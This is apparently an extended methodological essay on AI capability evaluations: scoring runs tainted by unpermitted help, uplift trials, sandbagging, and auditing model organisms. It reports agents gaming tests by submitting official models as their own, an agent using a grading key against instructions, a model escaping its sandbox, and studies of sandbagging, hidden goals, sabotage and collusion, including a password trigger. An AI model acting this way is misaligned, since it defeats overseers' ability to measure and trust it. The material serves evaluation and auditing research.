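(1,099 − 3) / 1,266 = 1,096 / 1,266 ≈ 86.57%.

If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have been 1,088/1,266, or 85.94%. Discarding them would have given 1,088/1,255, or 86.69%. The four treatments differ by at most 0.87 points, less than the margin of error of about 1.9 points for 1,266 problems. The choice of treatment mattered more for METR, because the cheating attempts in its evaluation included all its data on some of the most important tasks.

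Anthropic treated its single-agent result differently, marking the three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them. This lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The team's lead over the single agent stayed at 2.84 points. If Anthropic had marked the team's 11 answers as wrong too, the lead would have shrunk to about 2.2 points. The difference is small, but an evaluator who compares two systems should treat their affected runs the same way.

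Anthropic published the correction in a dated changelog at the front of the system card, with the old score, the new score and the reason. Anyone who had cited the old score could see what had changed.

### Bounds on the score

When an evaluator can't rerun the affected runs, the most defensible result is a range. Model M scores 55% if the 30 affected passes count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. This range assumes that none of the 60 failures was affected.

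The lower bound also assumes that the 110 apparently clean passes really are clean. If the monitor catches only 80% of affected passes, the 30 confirmed cases imply a total of 30 / 0.8 = 37.5. About 7.5 more are then hidden among the 110, and the lower bound becomes

(110 − 7.5) / 200 ≈ 51%.

The upper bound stays at 70% because the hidden cases already count as passes. For C apparently clean passes, A confirmed affected passes, n runs and a detection rate of d, the formulas are

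lower bound = (C − A(1 − d)/d) / n

upper bound = (C + A) / n.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. If the monitor caught 40 of 50 planted runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. At that rate, the monitor would have missed about 15 affected passes, and the lower bound would be 47%.

The number of confirmed cases can also depend on a threshold. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports only detections that the AI reviewers rated, on average, at least 5 out of 10 for confidence. The evaluator can calculate the bounds at a stricter and a looser threshold to see how much they change. The reviewers also flag cases where cheating led directly to the success, which is useful for scoring because an agent may break a rule without gaining anything from it.

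These bounds show how much the result depends on the affected runs. They are not a confidence interval, because they don't show how much the result might change with another set of tasks. With 200 separate tasks, the sampling error is about 7 points at the lower bound and 6 at the upper, so the full range is roughly 44% to 76%. The range is wider if the runs shared information, as M's did through the folder.

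A rerun can narrow the range. If M passes 12 of the 30 tasks again with the folder closed, its score is 61%. The only affected runs left are the about 7.5 that the monitor missed. If M would have failed all of those alone, the score would be 57%. Thirty extra runs have therefore reduced the range from 19 points to 4, before accounting for sampling error.

### A reporting template

Readers need enough detail to judge the range and recalculate it under a different assumption. The report on the bug-repair evaluation might contain the following.

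| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often Model M, in harness H, repairs the bugs in task set T with no AI help except from copies of itself |
| Permitted help | Up to four subagents per run, within the run's limit of two million tokens; full prompt attached |
| Reachable services | Recorded copy of the package server; by mistake, a results folder that all runs could read and write |
| Model and helper versions | For M and its subagents, the name requested, the name returned and the dates of the calls |
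| Review method and error rate | Two AI monitors read all 200 transcripts and people checked every flag; the monitors caught 40 of 50 planted cases |
| Affected runs | 30 passes and no failures, all through the results folder; list of tasks attached |
| Bounds | 51% to 70% before reruns; 57% to 61% after rerunning the 30 tasks with the folder closed; sampling error of about 7 points, or more if results within groups of runs are correlated |

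The entry on reachable services should describe what the runs could actually reach, including any mistakes, not just what the evaluator intended. If people will quote only one sentence, that sentence should include the range: "Model M repaired between 57% and 61% of the bugs without unpermitted help, before accounting for sampling error."

The report should also say who could change or block it. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

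### Official guidance and the STREAM standard

The main US guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. In early December, NIST's list of announcements showed no final version.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft calls internet access a particularly consequential choice and recommends confidence intervals and qualified claims. The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for each task and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. Task results and transcripts would both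 let a reader recalculate M's score under any of the four treatments.

A companion document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. The assumption about affected runs belongs in that model. NIST has also started work on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. The first draft of its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

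The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives the most direct official advice on affected runs. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU wrote it, building on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators who find a problem to document it, decide whether to rerun the affected parts and record what they did. It also advises them to label their logs to show how runs are related, which would help a reader match each rerun to the original, and to check AI monitors against human judgements. But it gives no rule for scoring a run that the evaluator can't repeat, and it leaves the interpretation of results and the special problems of agent evaluations to other documents.

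Unpermitted help can undermine an evaluation's internal validity (the result is not a product of flaws in the method), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 10, 2025) requires all three in evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks, under Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

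The same appendix requires developers to bring out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this as minimising both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Counting every affected pass as a failure could conflict with that requirement because it may hide the model's abilities, while counting them as successes could credit the model with abilities it lacks. A developer who follows the Code therefore has good reason to repeat the affected runs, or at least to report both bounds.

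STREAM is a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts and presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They intend to update it, but version 1, from August 2025, appears to be the latest. The standard assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

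STREAM's checklist already covers part of the template, including the exact model versions, the active safeguards, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also covers results under alternative test conditions, where scores with and without help would fit naturally. Adding some of its other items would improve the template, such as which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether there was notable disagreement about the interpretation.

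However, the checklist has no specific items on which other AIs the model could reach, how many runs were affected, or how many affected runs the review probably missed. A developer could therefore complete every item and still publish a score that depends heavily on unpermitted help. Evaluators who use STREAM should add these three items.

Some of this information, such as a transcript that shows how to make a toxin, may be too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party. The same arrangement could work for the list of affected runs, with the third party confirming the count and recalculating the bounds.

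## Dangerous-capability evaluations: measuring what a user with other AIs could do

A model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation overstates what it can do by itself if it had help that nobody noticed. But if the evaluator banned all help, the score may understate what a malicious user could achieve, because such a user can consult several AIs at once and won't follow rules on permitted help.

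### What each error costs

An overstated score may lead a developer to restrict a fairly harmless model. The safeguards would also interrupt honest users, but the developer can lift them later. If the score is too low, the developer may release a model that helps someone kill large numbers of people, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

A simple calculation shows how much this should tilt the decision. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless model and L the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Restricting is the better choice whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

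C / (C + L).

If the second error is 100 times as bad as the first, this is 1/101, or about 1%. Nobody can measure the ratio precisely, but a developer who accepts one anywhere near 100 should restrict a model on evidence far too weak to prove it dangerous.

Overstating a model's score can also cause harm. If Model H supplied the dangerous knowledge and the evaluator attributes it to Model M, the developer will put safeguards on M while H stays open to everyone.

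### Evidence for "it can" and "it cannot"

An evaluator may need only a few successes to conclude that a model can do something dangerous. But the evaluator must confirm from the log that the model did the work itself, and must check that luck is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can, because the claim covers every way a user might try. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, a user who also made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

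The evaluator also has to try hard to bring out the model's ability. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve small language models by training them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The small models scored 7.5% before any training, so an evaluator who tried only OpenCode would have concluded that the agent could hardly improve them.

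AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar effect. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software test by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

Safeguards can also cause a low score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without Fable 5's classifiers describes a version the public can't reach. That is a fair objection for customers, but risk assessors have to consider people who get around the classifiers or steal the weights. Anthropic therefore runs many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

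### Cyberattacks: the internet or an isolated range

A cyber range is a simulated network that an AI can attack without harming anyone. The main reason to connect it to the internet is realism, which is why AISI allowed open access in July 2026. The main drawback is that a success may then depend on other agents' work, as AISI's tests and OpenAI's incident in the same month showed.

The choice between an isolated range and open internet access depends on which conclusion the evaluator wants to support. Success in an isolated range is strong evidence that the model can carry out the attack, but failure is weak evidence that it can't, because the model may have needed something from the internet. Open access makes failure stronger evidence and success weaker evidence.

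An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both by working in stages:

1. Build an isolated range with recorded copies of the tools, documentation and lists of known flaws that an attacker would use. Add one or two helper models that the tested model can call only through the evaluator's gateway.
2. Run the model with and without the helpers. If it reaches the danger threshold without them, stop, because open access can't make that finding stronger.
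3. If it falls short, have a security expert read the failed runs and list what the model was missing. Add those resources to the recorded copies and repeat the test.
4. Use the live internet only for the few tasks where the expert thinks recorded copies can't stand in for it, and have someone watch those runs as they happen.

The third stage takes the most work, and an expert may not think of everything a determined attacker would find. But I expect this stage to miss less than a single test in a bare sandbox would, and a later evaluator can repeat it with the same files.

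Models with strong hacking skills are also the most likely to break out of the test range. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but an evaluator who finds such a breach can no longer assume the model used only the resources provided.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other half had none. This design can show how much AI helps people compared with having no AI, but not how much one new model adds for someone who already uses the others.

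### Biology: what the comparison group could use

The same problem affects biology, where several recent trials have measured "uplift", the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The other group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

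In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. The models are also out of date, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do today.

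The effect was much larger for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, and those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AISI found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol by 4.7, though the probability of success rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of non-experts using only the internet had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

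In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same models, so evaluators should also test the models without a human user.

All three comparison groups were supposed to work without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists secret AI use in such groups as a threat to a trial's validity. If a share q of the comparison group uses AI and benefits as much as the group given AI, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − q) times the true one. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally. Even if all four had benefited fully, the difference would have shrunk by only about 5%. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

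Deliberately giving the comparison group an AI changes the result far more. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, people with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology protocol. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet. Another summary, *Section 2*, gives 6.6 for people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. People with Mythos Preview therefore averaged 7.3 fewer failures than people with only the internet, but only 2.3 fewer than people with Opus 4.6.

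The first difference is evidence of what AI now lets people do, and the second is evidence of what this model adds for someone who already has its predecessor. The smaller difference is much harder to measure. If individual results vary equally in both cases, a trial needs about ten times as many participants to measure a difference of 2.3 with the same relative precision as one of 7.3. Developers rarely have that many. In Anthropic's June 2026 trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet.

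A better trial would have three groups. The first gets the internet without AI, the second also gets the AIs that anyone can already use, and the third gets all of that plus the new model. The difference between the third and first groups measures the total effect of AI, and the difference between the third and second measures the new model's added effect.

### Combining several models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that models judged safe separately can be riskier when someone combines them. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to let participants in their trial use several models at once, and Hong and colleagues also let participants switch between models. But neither trial had a group that could use only one model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from combining models.

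To measure how much combining models helps, the evaluator can first identify the best single model. One group then uses only that model, while another uses all the models with the same total time and token budget. If the first group scores 55% and the second scores 58%, combining models adds 3 percentage points. If the evaluator instead compared the combination with the average model, much of the gain could come from access to a better model.

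Anthropic has tested a simple form of help from another model. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to analyse and design RNA sequences, first by itself and then with eight scored reports from attempts by Mythos Preview. Most of its results were better with the reports. But the budget also rose from two hours of tool use and one million tokens to 24 hours and two million tokens, so the improvement may partly come from the larger budget. A third condition with the larger budget and no reports would have separated the two effects.

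### AI research: training a model or submitting someone else's

AI researchers routinely use other models to write code, produce training data and grade answers. A test that bans all such use will understate what an AI could do in a real laboratory, but allowing it may lead evaluators to credit the AI with another model's ability.

*PostTrainBench* illustrates both problems. Each agent received a small "base" model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It had ten hours on one powerful processor to improve the model's score on a chosen test. The agent could search the web but could not train on the test's questions or submit a different model.

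The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% before training to 23.2%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes this as a 23% improvement over the baseline, but 23.2% is the final score, not the improvement. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%, so much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to format their answers properly.

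The official versions of the same small models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. An agent that downloaded them and submitted them as its own work would therefore more than double the best agent's score. One agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts to train its model, and said so in a comment in its script. Claude had done the same in an earlier version of the test with simpler instructions.

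Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for such cases and gave every flagged run the untrained model's score. Scoring the agent as if it had achieved nothing is reasonable for ranking agents but could understate a dangerous ability. The judge also raised 23 flags for contamination with test material, 12 of them in the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent.

Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used a helper that the rules had forbidden. Some of the tests need an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agents had an OpenAI API key and an instruction to use it only for grading. After about two and a half hours, the agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. About seven hours in, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

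An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the key outside the sandbox and letting the agent send its model to a separate grading service. To catch substituted models, the evaluator can rerun the agent's training script on the original base model, with downloads of other models blocked, and check that the result performs about as well. Comparing the submitted file's digest with those of published models is quicker, but a little extra training would change the digest.

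A ban on help also rules out distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), and Rank and colleagues expect that catching up with the official models will probably require distillation or other advanced methods. The evaluator could therefore add a condition in which agents may buy a fixed amount of training data from a named helper. As a baseline, a standard script would train the same base model on data from the same helper. If the agent's model scores 45% and the script's scores 40%, the agent's own decisions added 5 points.

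These tests still provide little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends also tracking how researchers spend their time, how many of them a company employs and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is similarly based on the whole company. It is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, or if a model can replace the company's researchers.

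In September 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 did not meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A measure like this covers every model the company uses and all the help they give one another, so it is suitable for judging total risk but can't show which model caused the acceleration.

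### Sandbagging when a helper is present

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a particular problem in dangerous-capability evaluations because it makes a "cannot do it" result unreliable. AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but at that time it had no evidence that they did so on their own initiative. In 2026 Anthropic noticed that helpful-only versions of its models, which evaluators use to find out the most a model can do, occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

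A strong helper can hide sandbagging. If Model H solves 90% of the tasks, the two together will score about 90% whether or not Model M deliberately underperforms. This hardly affects an estimate of what a user with both models could do on those tasks, but it could hide an ability in M that matters on tasks H can't solve.

A weak helper can make an honest model look as if it is sandbagging. Anthropic saw something similar when it asked models to predict whether altered shells of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It tested each model by itself and with ESM-2, an AI trained on protein sequences, and compared the results with ESM-2 alone. In other runs it supplied training data, some of which came from a different type of the virus.

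With that data, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse than in the simpler conditions, while Mythos 5 did about as well. Anthropic attributes the earlier models' drop to poor judgment about which tools to use. An evaluator who had seen only those runs might have concluded that the models lacked the ability or were hiding it.

The invented scores below show which comparisons can tell the explanations apart.

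| Test condition | M lacks the ability | M sandbags | A weak helper misleads M |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a strong helper | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| With a weak helper | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| Alone, dangerous tasks | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Alone, harmless tasks of equal difficulty | 30% | 60% | 60% |

All three models score about the same in both conditions with a helper, so those conditions don't distinguish them. Removing the helper shows which model it was misleading. The harmless tasks then show which model is sandbagging, because that model does well only when the subject isn't dangerous.

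The evaluator has to count refusals separately, because a model that openly declines isn't sandbagging. They also need to check that the harmless tasks are equally difficult, for example by giving both sets to human experts. A model that recognises both sets as tests might underperform on both. To check for this, the evaluator could train it briefly on a few solved examples. If its score jumps to 60%, it probably had most of the ability already, since it couldn't have learned much from a few examples.

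If the helper is a copy of the tested model, it may sandbag too. At least one helper should therefore come from another developer, and the evaluator should know from separate tests how capable that helper is.

### Total risk and added risk

Suppose a developer restricts any model whose success rate on a set of dangerous tasks is above 50%. Model M solves 30% of the tasks alone, publicly available helpers solve 55% without it, and together they solve 58%. The developer would restrict M if the threshold applies to M with the helpers, but not if it applies to M alone.

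| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| M's own ability must stay below 50% | 30% | Release |
| Total ability with helpers must stay below 50% | 58% | Restrict |
| M must add no more than 5 points | 58 − 55 = 3 points | Release |

The first rule does not account for the help that a malicious user could easily get. If the helpers alone had solved only 35% and the total were still 58%, M would have added 23 points, yet this rule would still allow its release.

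The second rule is based on what people could do once M is available, which is what matters to a potential victim. But the helpers had already passed 50% before M existed, so the rule would restrict every new model, including one that adds nothing. Restricting M would reduce the total only from 58% to 55%. The remaining 55% is a reason to strengthen defences or put safeguards on the helpers, but M's developer may have no power over them.

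The third rule avoids this problem by measuring the difference the release would make, but it lets small additions accumulate. If five developers each release a model that adds 3 points, the total rises from 55% to 70%, even though every release passed. A developer could also benefit from its own earlier releases, because each one raises the baseline for the next.

Added risk also takes more evidence to measure. With 400 separate tasks in each condition, the margin of error is about 7 points, so M might add as many as 10 points. Using the same tasks in both conditions would reduce the margin to about 3 points if adding M turned 6% of the tasks from failures into successes and 3% from successes into failures. Showing that M adds less than 5 points would still take about 860 tasks.

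I think a developer should use both rules, total ability to judge how urgently society needs defences and added ability to decide whether to release a particular model. To stop small additions from accumulating unnoticed, the developer can measure each release against the helpers available on a fixed date. If that baseline is 55% and the limit is 5 points, a first release that adds 3 points passes, but a second that adds another 3 brings the total to 61% and fails. This may seem unfair to the second developer, who added no more than the first. A fixed baseline would also do little unless the developers agreed on the date and the limit.

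The baseline should include only helpers that a malicious user could get. Open-weight models belong there because nobody can withdraw them. A closed model with strong safeguards belongs there only to the extent that people can get around the safeguards.

Neither rule measures harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* project asked people for forecasts before and after telling them the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts are only judgments, but they are a reason not to assume that risk rises as much as test scores do.

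### Which baseline Anthropic uses

In its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic doesn't specify which other AIs it assumes a user has. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

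CB-2 is closer to a total-risk rule, because it concerns what a well-resourced team could accomplish with the model, and such a team would presumably use other AIs too. For expert testers, Anthropic measures uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A new model could therefore get a high score for information that several older models already provide.

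Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". A trial whose comparison group has only the internet can't show that a model provides such uplift, because "anywhere else" includes other companies' models.

Anthropic also compares new models with its own earlier ones. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.8 remained low, noting that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The comparison is evidence that Opus 4.8 had no abilities beyond those Anthropic had already studied. But because only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, it doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 added to what the public could use. In July, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which was generally available, although with classifiers that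 block some dangerous requests.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the person they describe already has AI assistance. Many developers have also published little evidence from trials with people. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial, and Anthropic's comparison group had only basic internet resources.

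A developer could fix the wording without changing how strict the threshold is. For example:

> We will restrict Model M if people who use it with the AIs publicly available on December 1, 2026 succeed on more than 50% of these tasks, and if M accounts for more than 5 percentage points of that success rate. We will repeat the test every six months with an updated list of AIs and report results for both the old and new lists.

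The six-month interval matches a recommendation in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* to run long, rigorous trials separately from commercial release schedules, because they don't fit those schedules. GovAI also recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts. Experts may already know which AI to consult for which problem, so banning other models would distort the results most in trials with them.

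## Model-organism tests: checking whether auditors can find hidden help

Planted runs measure how well a monitor catches help that the evaluator arranged. They don't show whether auditors (the people or AIs checking a model for hidden behaviour) would catch a model that seeks forbidden help on its own and hides it. Model organisms can test this because their makers know what behaviour is hidden in them.

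### How researchers make and use a model organism

Researchers usually start with an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. To make a model that sandbags on maths, for instance, they could train it to answer maths questions wrongly. They may also train it to deny this when asked. After checking that the model has the intended property, they give it to auditors who don't know what the property is, ideally along with models that lack it. They then count how often the auditors are right.

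If auditors find nothing in a company's new model, they may have missed something or there may be nothing to find. Testing auditors on a model organism that was successfully trained to break a rule removes this ambiguity, because if they find nothing, they have missed the rule-breaking. A result such as "these auditors found 15 of 20 models trained to break this rule" therefore shows how well the audit method works on such models. To use that result as evidence that a company's model follows the rule, someone has to audit that model and assume that rule-breaking would be about as easy to find there as in the organisms.

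Researchers also need to show that an organism is hiding an ability rather than lacking it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers did this by training a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They inserted a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples, which should teach the model to respond only to the right one. Anyone with the password can measure the hidden ability, while auditors without it see only the weak performance.

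### What auditors have found so far

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the reward models that score an AI's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the goal. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. The team members can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

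AI auditors can start afresh on each attempt. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this model organism while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Sandbagging proved harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), AISI and its partners gave a team of auditors five models. Two were password-locked sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was an unusual indentation in its tool description. The other three models were benign, but two of these had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

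Each sandbagging model organism had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task, and the difference had to be significant under McNemar's test on 100 samples. The password could not hint at the task. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They classified only Oak correctly, gave each benign model a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They then had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its performance enough to reveal that it was sandbagging, but the auditors became less sure about Oak. They finished with two of five right, while random guessing would average 2.5. Training sometimes improved benign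 models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

AuditBench has many more organisms. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue.

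How the organisms learned their behaviour mattered at least as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of organism and 22.2% on the hardest. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model.

Auditors may also miss a model organism because it barely shows its behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the researchers had to be 95% confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than the original model.

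A more recent game tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results correctly classified all five models. The AI auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The test was fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

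| Experiment | Organisms found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, human teams | Three of four teams found the one organism | No benign models |
| AISI, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| AISI, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| AuditBench, AI auditor with its best tool | 58.0% of runs | No benign models |
| Anthropic, 2026, human with AI auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

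### When the organism or the auditor can consult other AIs

An organism with web access might read about the test. AISI has published its organisms and selected transcripts, and AuditBench's developers have published their models, training data and auditing agent. A capable organism could learn from this material what auditors look for and avoid it. Researchers should therefore keep the description of a new test secret until the test is over. Before it starts, they can write down the hidden property, the audit methods and the criteria for success, and publish only a cryptographic hash of the document. When they release the document afterwards, readers can use the hash to check that nobody changed it.

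Auditors need to know very little in advance. *Distill to Detect* (2026) told its AI auditors to look for a hidden preference without saying what it was. In its version of the AuditBench test, a session succeeded only if the final report named the actual preference, such as owls or Fanta.

A helper without the trained property can also answer in the organism's place. If the helper is strong, auditors may clear an organism that sandbags. AISI's auditors avoided this because they had the models' weights and could run each model themselves. If auditors have to use a provider's interface, the evaluator should log every helper and count only sessions in which the organism itself answered. If the trained property is delegation, the helper has to stay available, and the log shows whether the organism used it.

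An AI auditor might look up the answer. AuditBench's organisms all receive a prompt that calls them "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and anyone who searches for that name can find the published list of 14 behaviours. An auditor with ten guesses could pick ten behaviours from the list at random and include the right one about 71% of the time (10/14). Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved only 58.0% with its best tool. The tools described for that agent don't include web search, but a newer auditor may have seen the list in training. A fair test therefore needs both unpublished behaviours and an auditor that can't search for them.

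Finally, the auditor may be related to the organism and share its blind spots, like the related monitors discussed earlier. Treutlein and colleagues measured how often their organisms committed sabotage by using the model they had made the organisms from as the grader. An unrelated auditor is safer, although the relationship doesn't always matter. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had auditors from three model families review the same 40 runs. They agreed every time, but only because none of them flagged any runs, so they could all have missed the same thing. In a better check, auditors from all three families detected obvious cheating that the researchers already knew about in five earlier runs.

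### Organisms that delegate when told not to

To test whether an audit would catch unpermitted help, an evaluator could train models to consult a helper when the rules forbid it and to leave this out of their final report. These model organisms would serve as positive controls, meaning cases where a working audit should find the hidden help. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so this design is an inference from related experiments.

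The closest study, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), simulated committees of AI agents that discussed a case and then voted. In some committees, a few agents had secret instructions to push for the option that the evidence did not support. The study tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It also gave some agents the same secret instructions with a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse.

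A previously published type of probe could not tell the colluders from these refusers because it had learned to detect the instructions rather than the decision to follow them. The best new probe separated the two groups perfectly when the instructions were in the text the model was processing. When the researchers removed them, the probe ranked a random colluder above a random refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test of hidden delegation therefore needs to include models that could get the same help but don't. Otherwise auditors could score well by flagging every run with a reachable helper.

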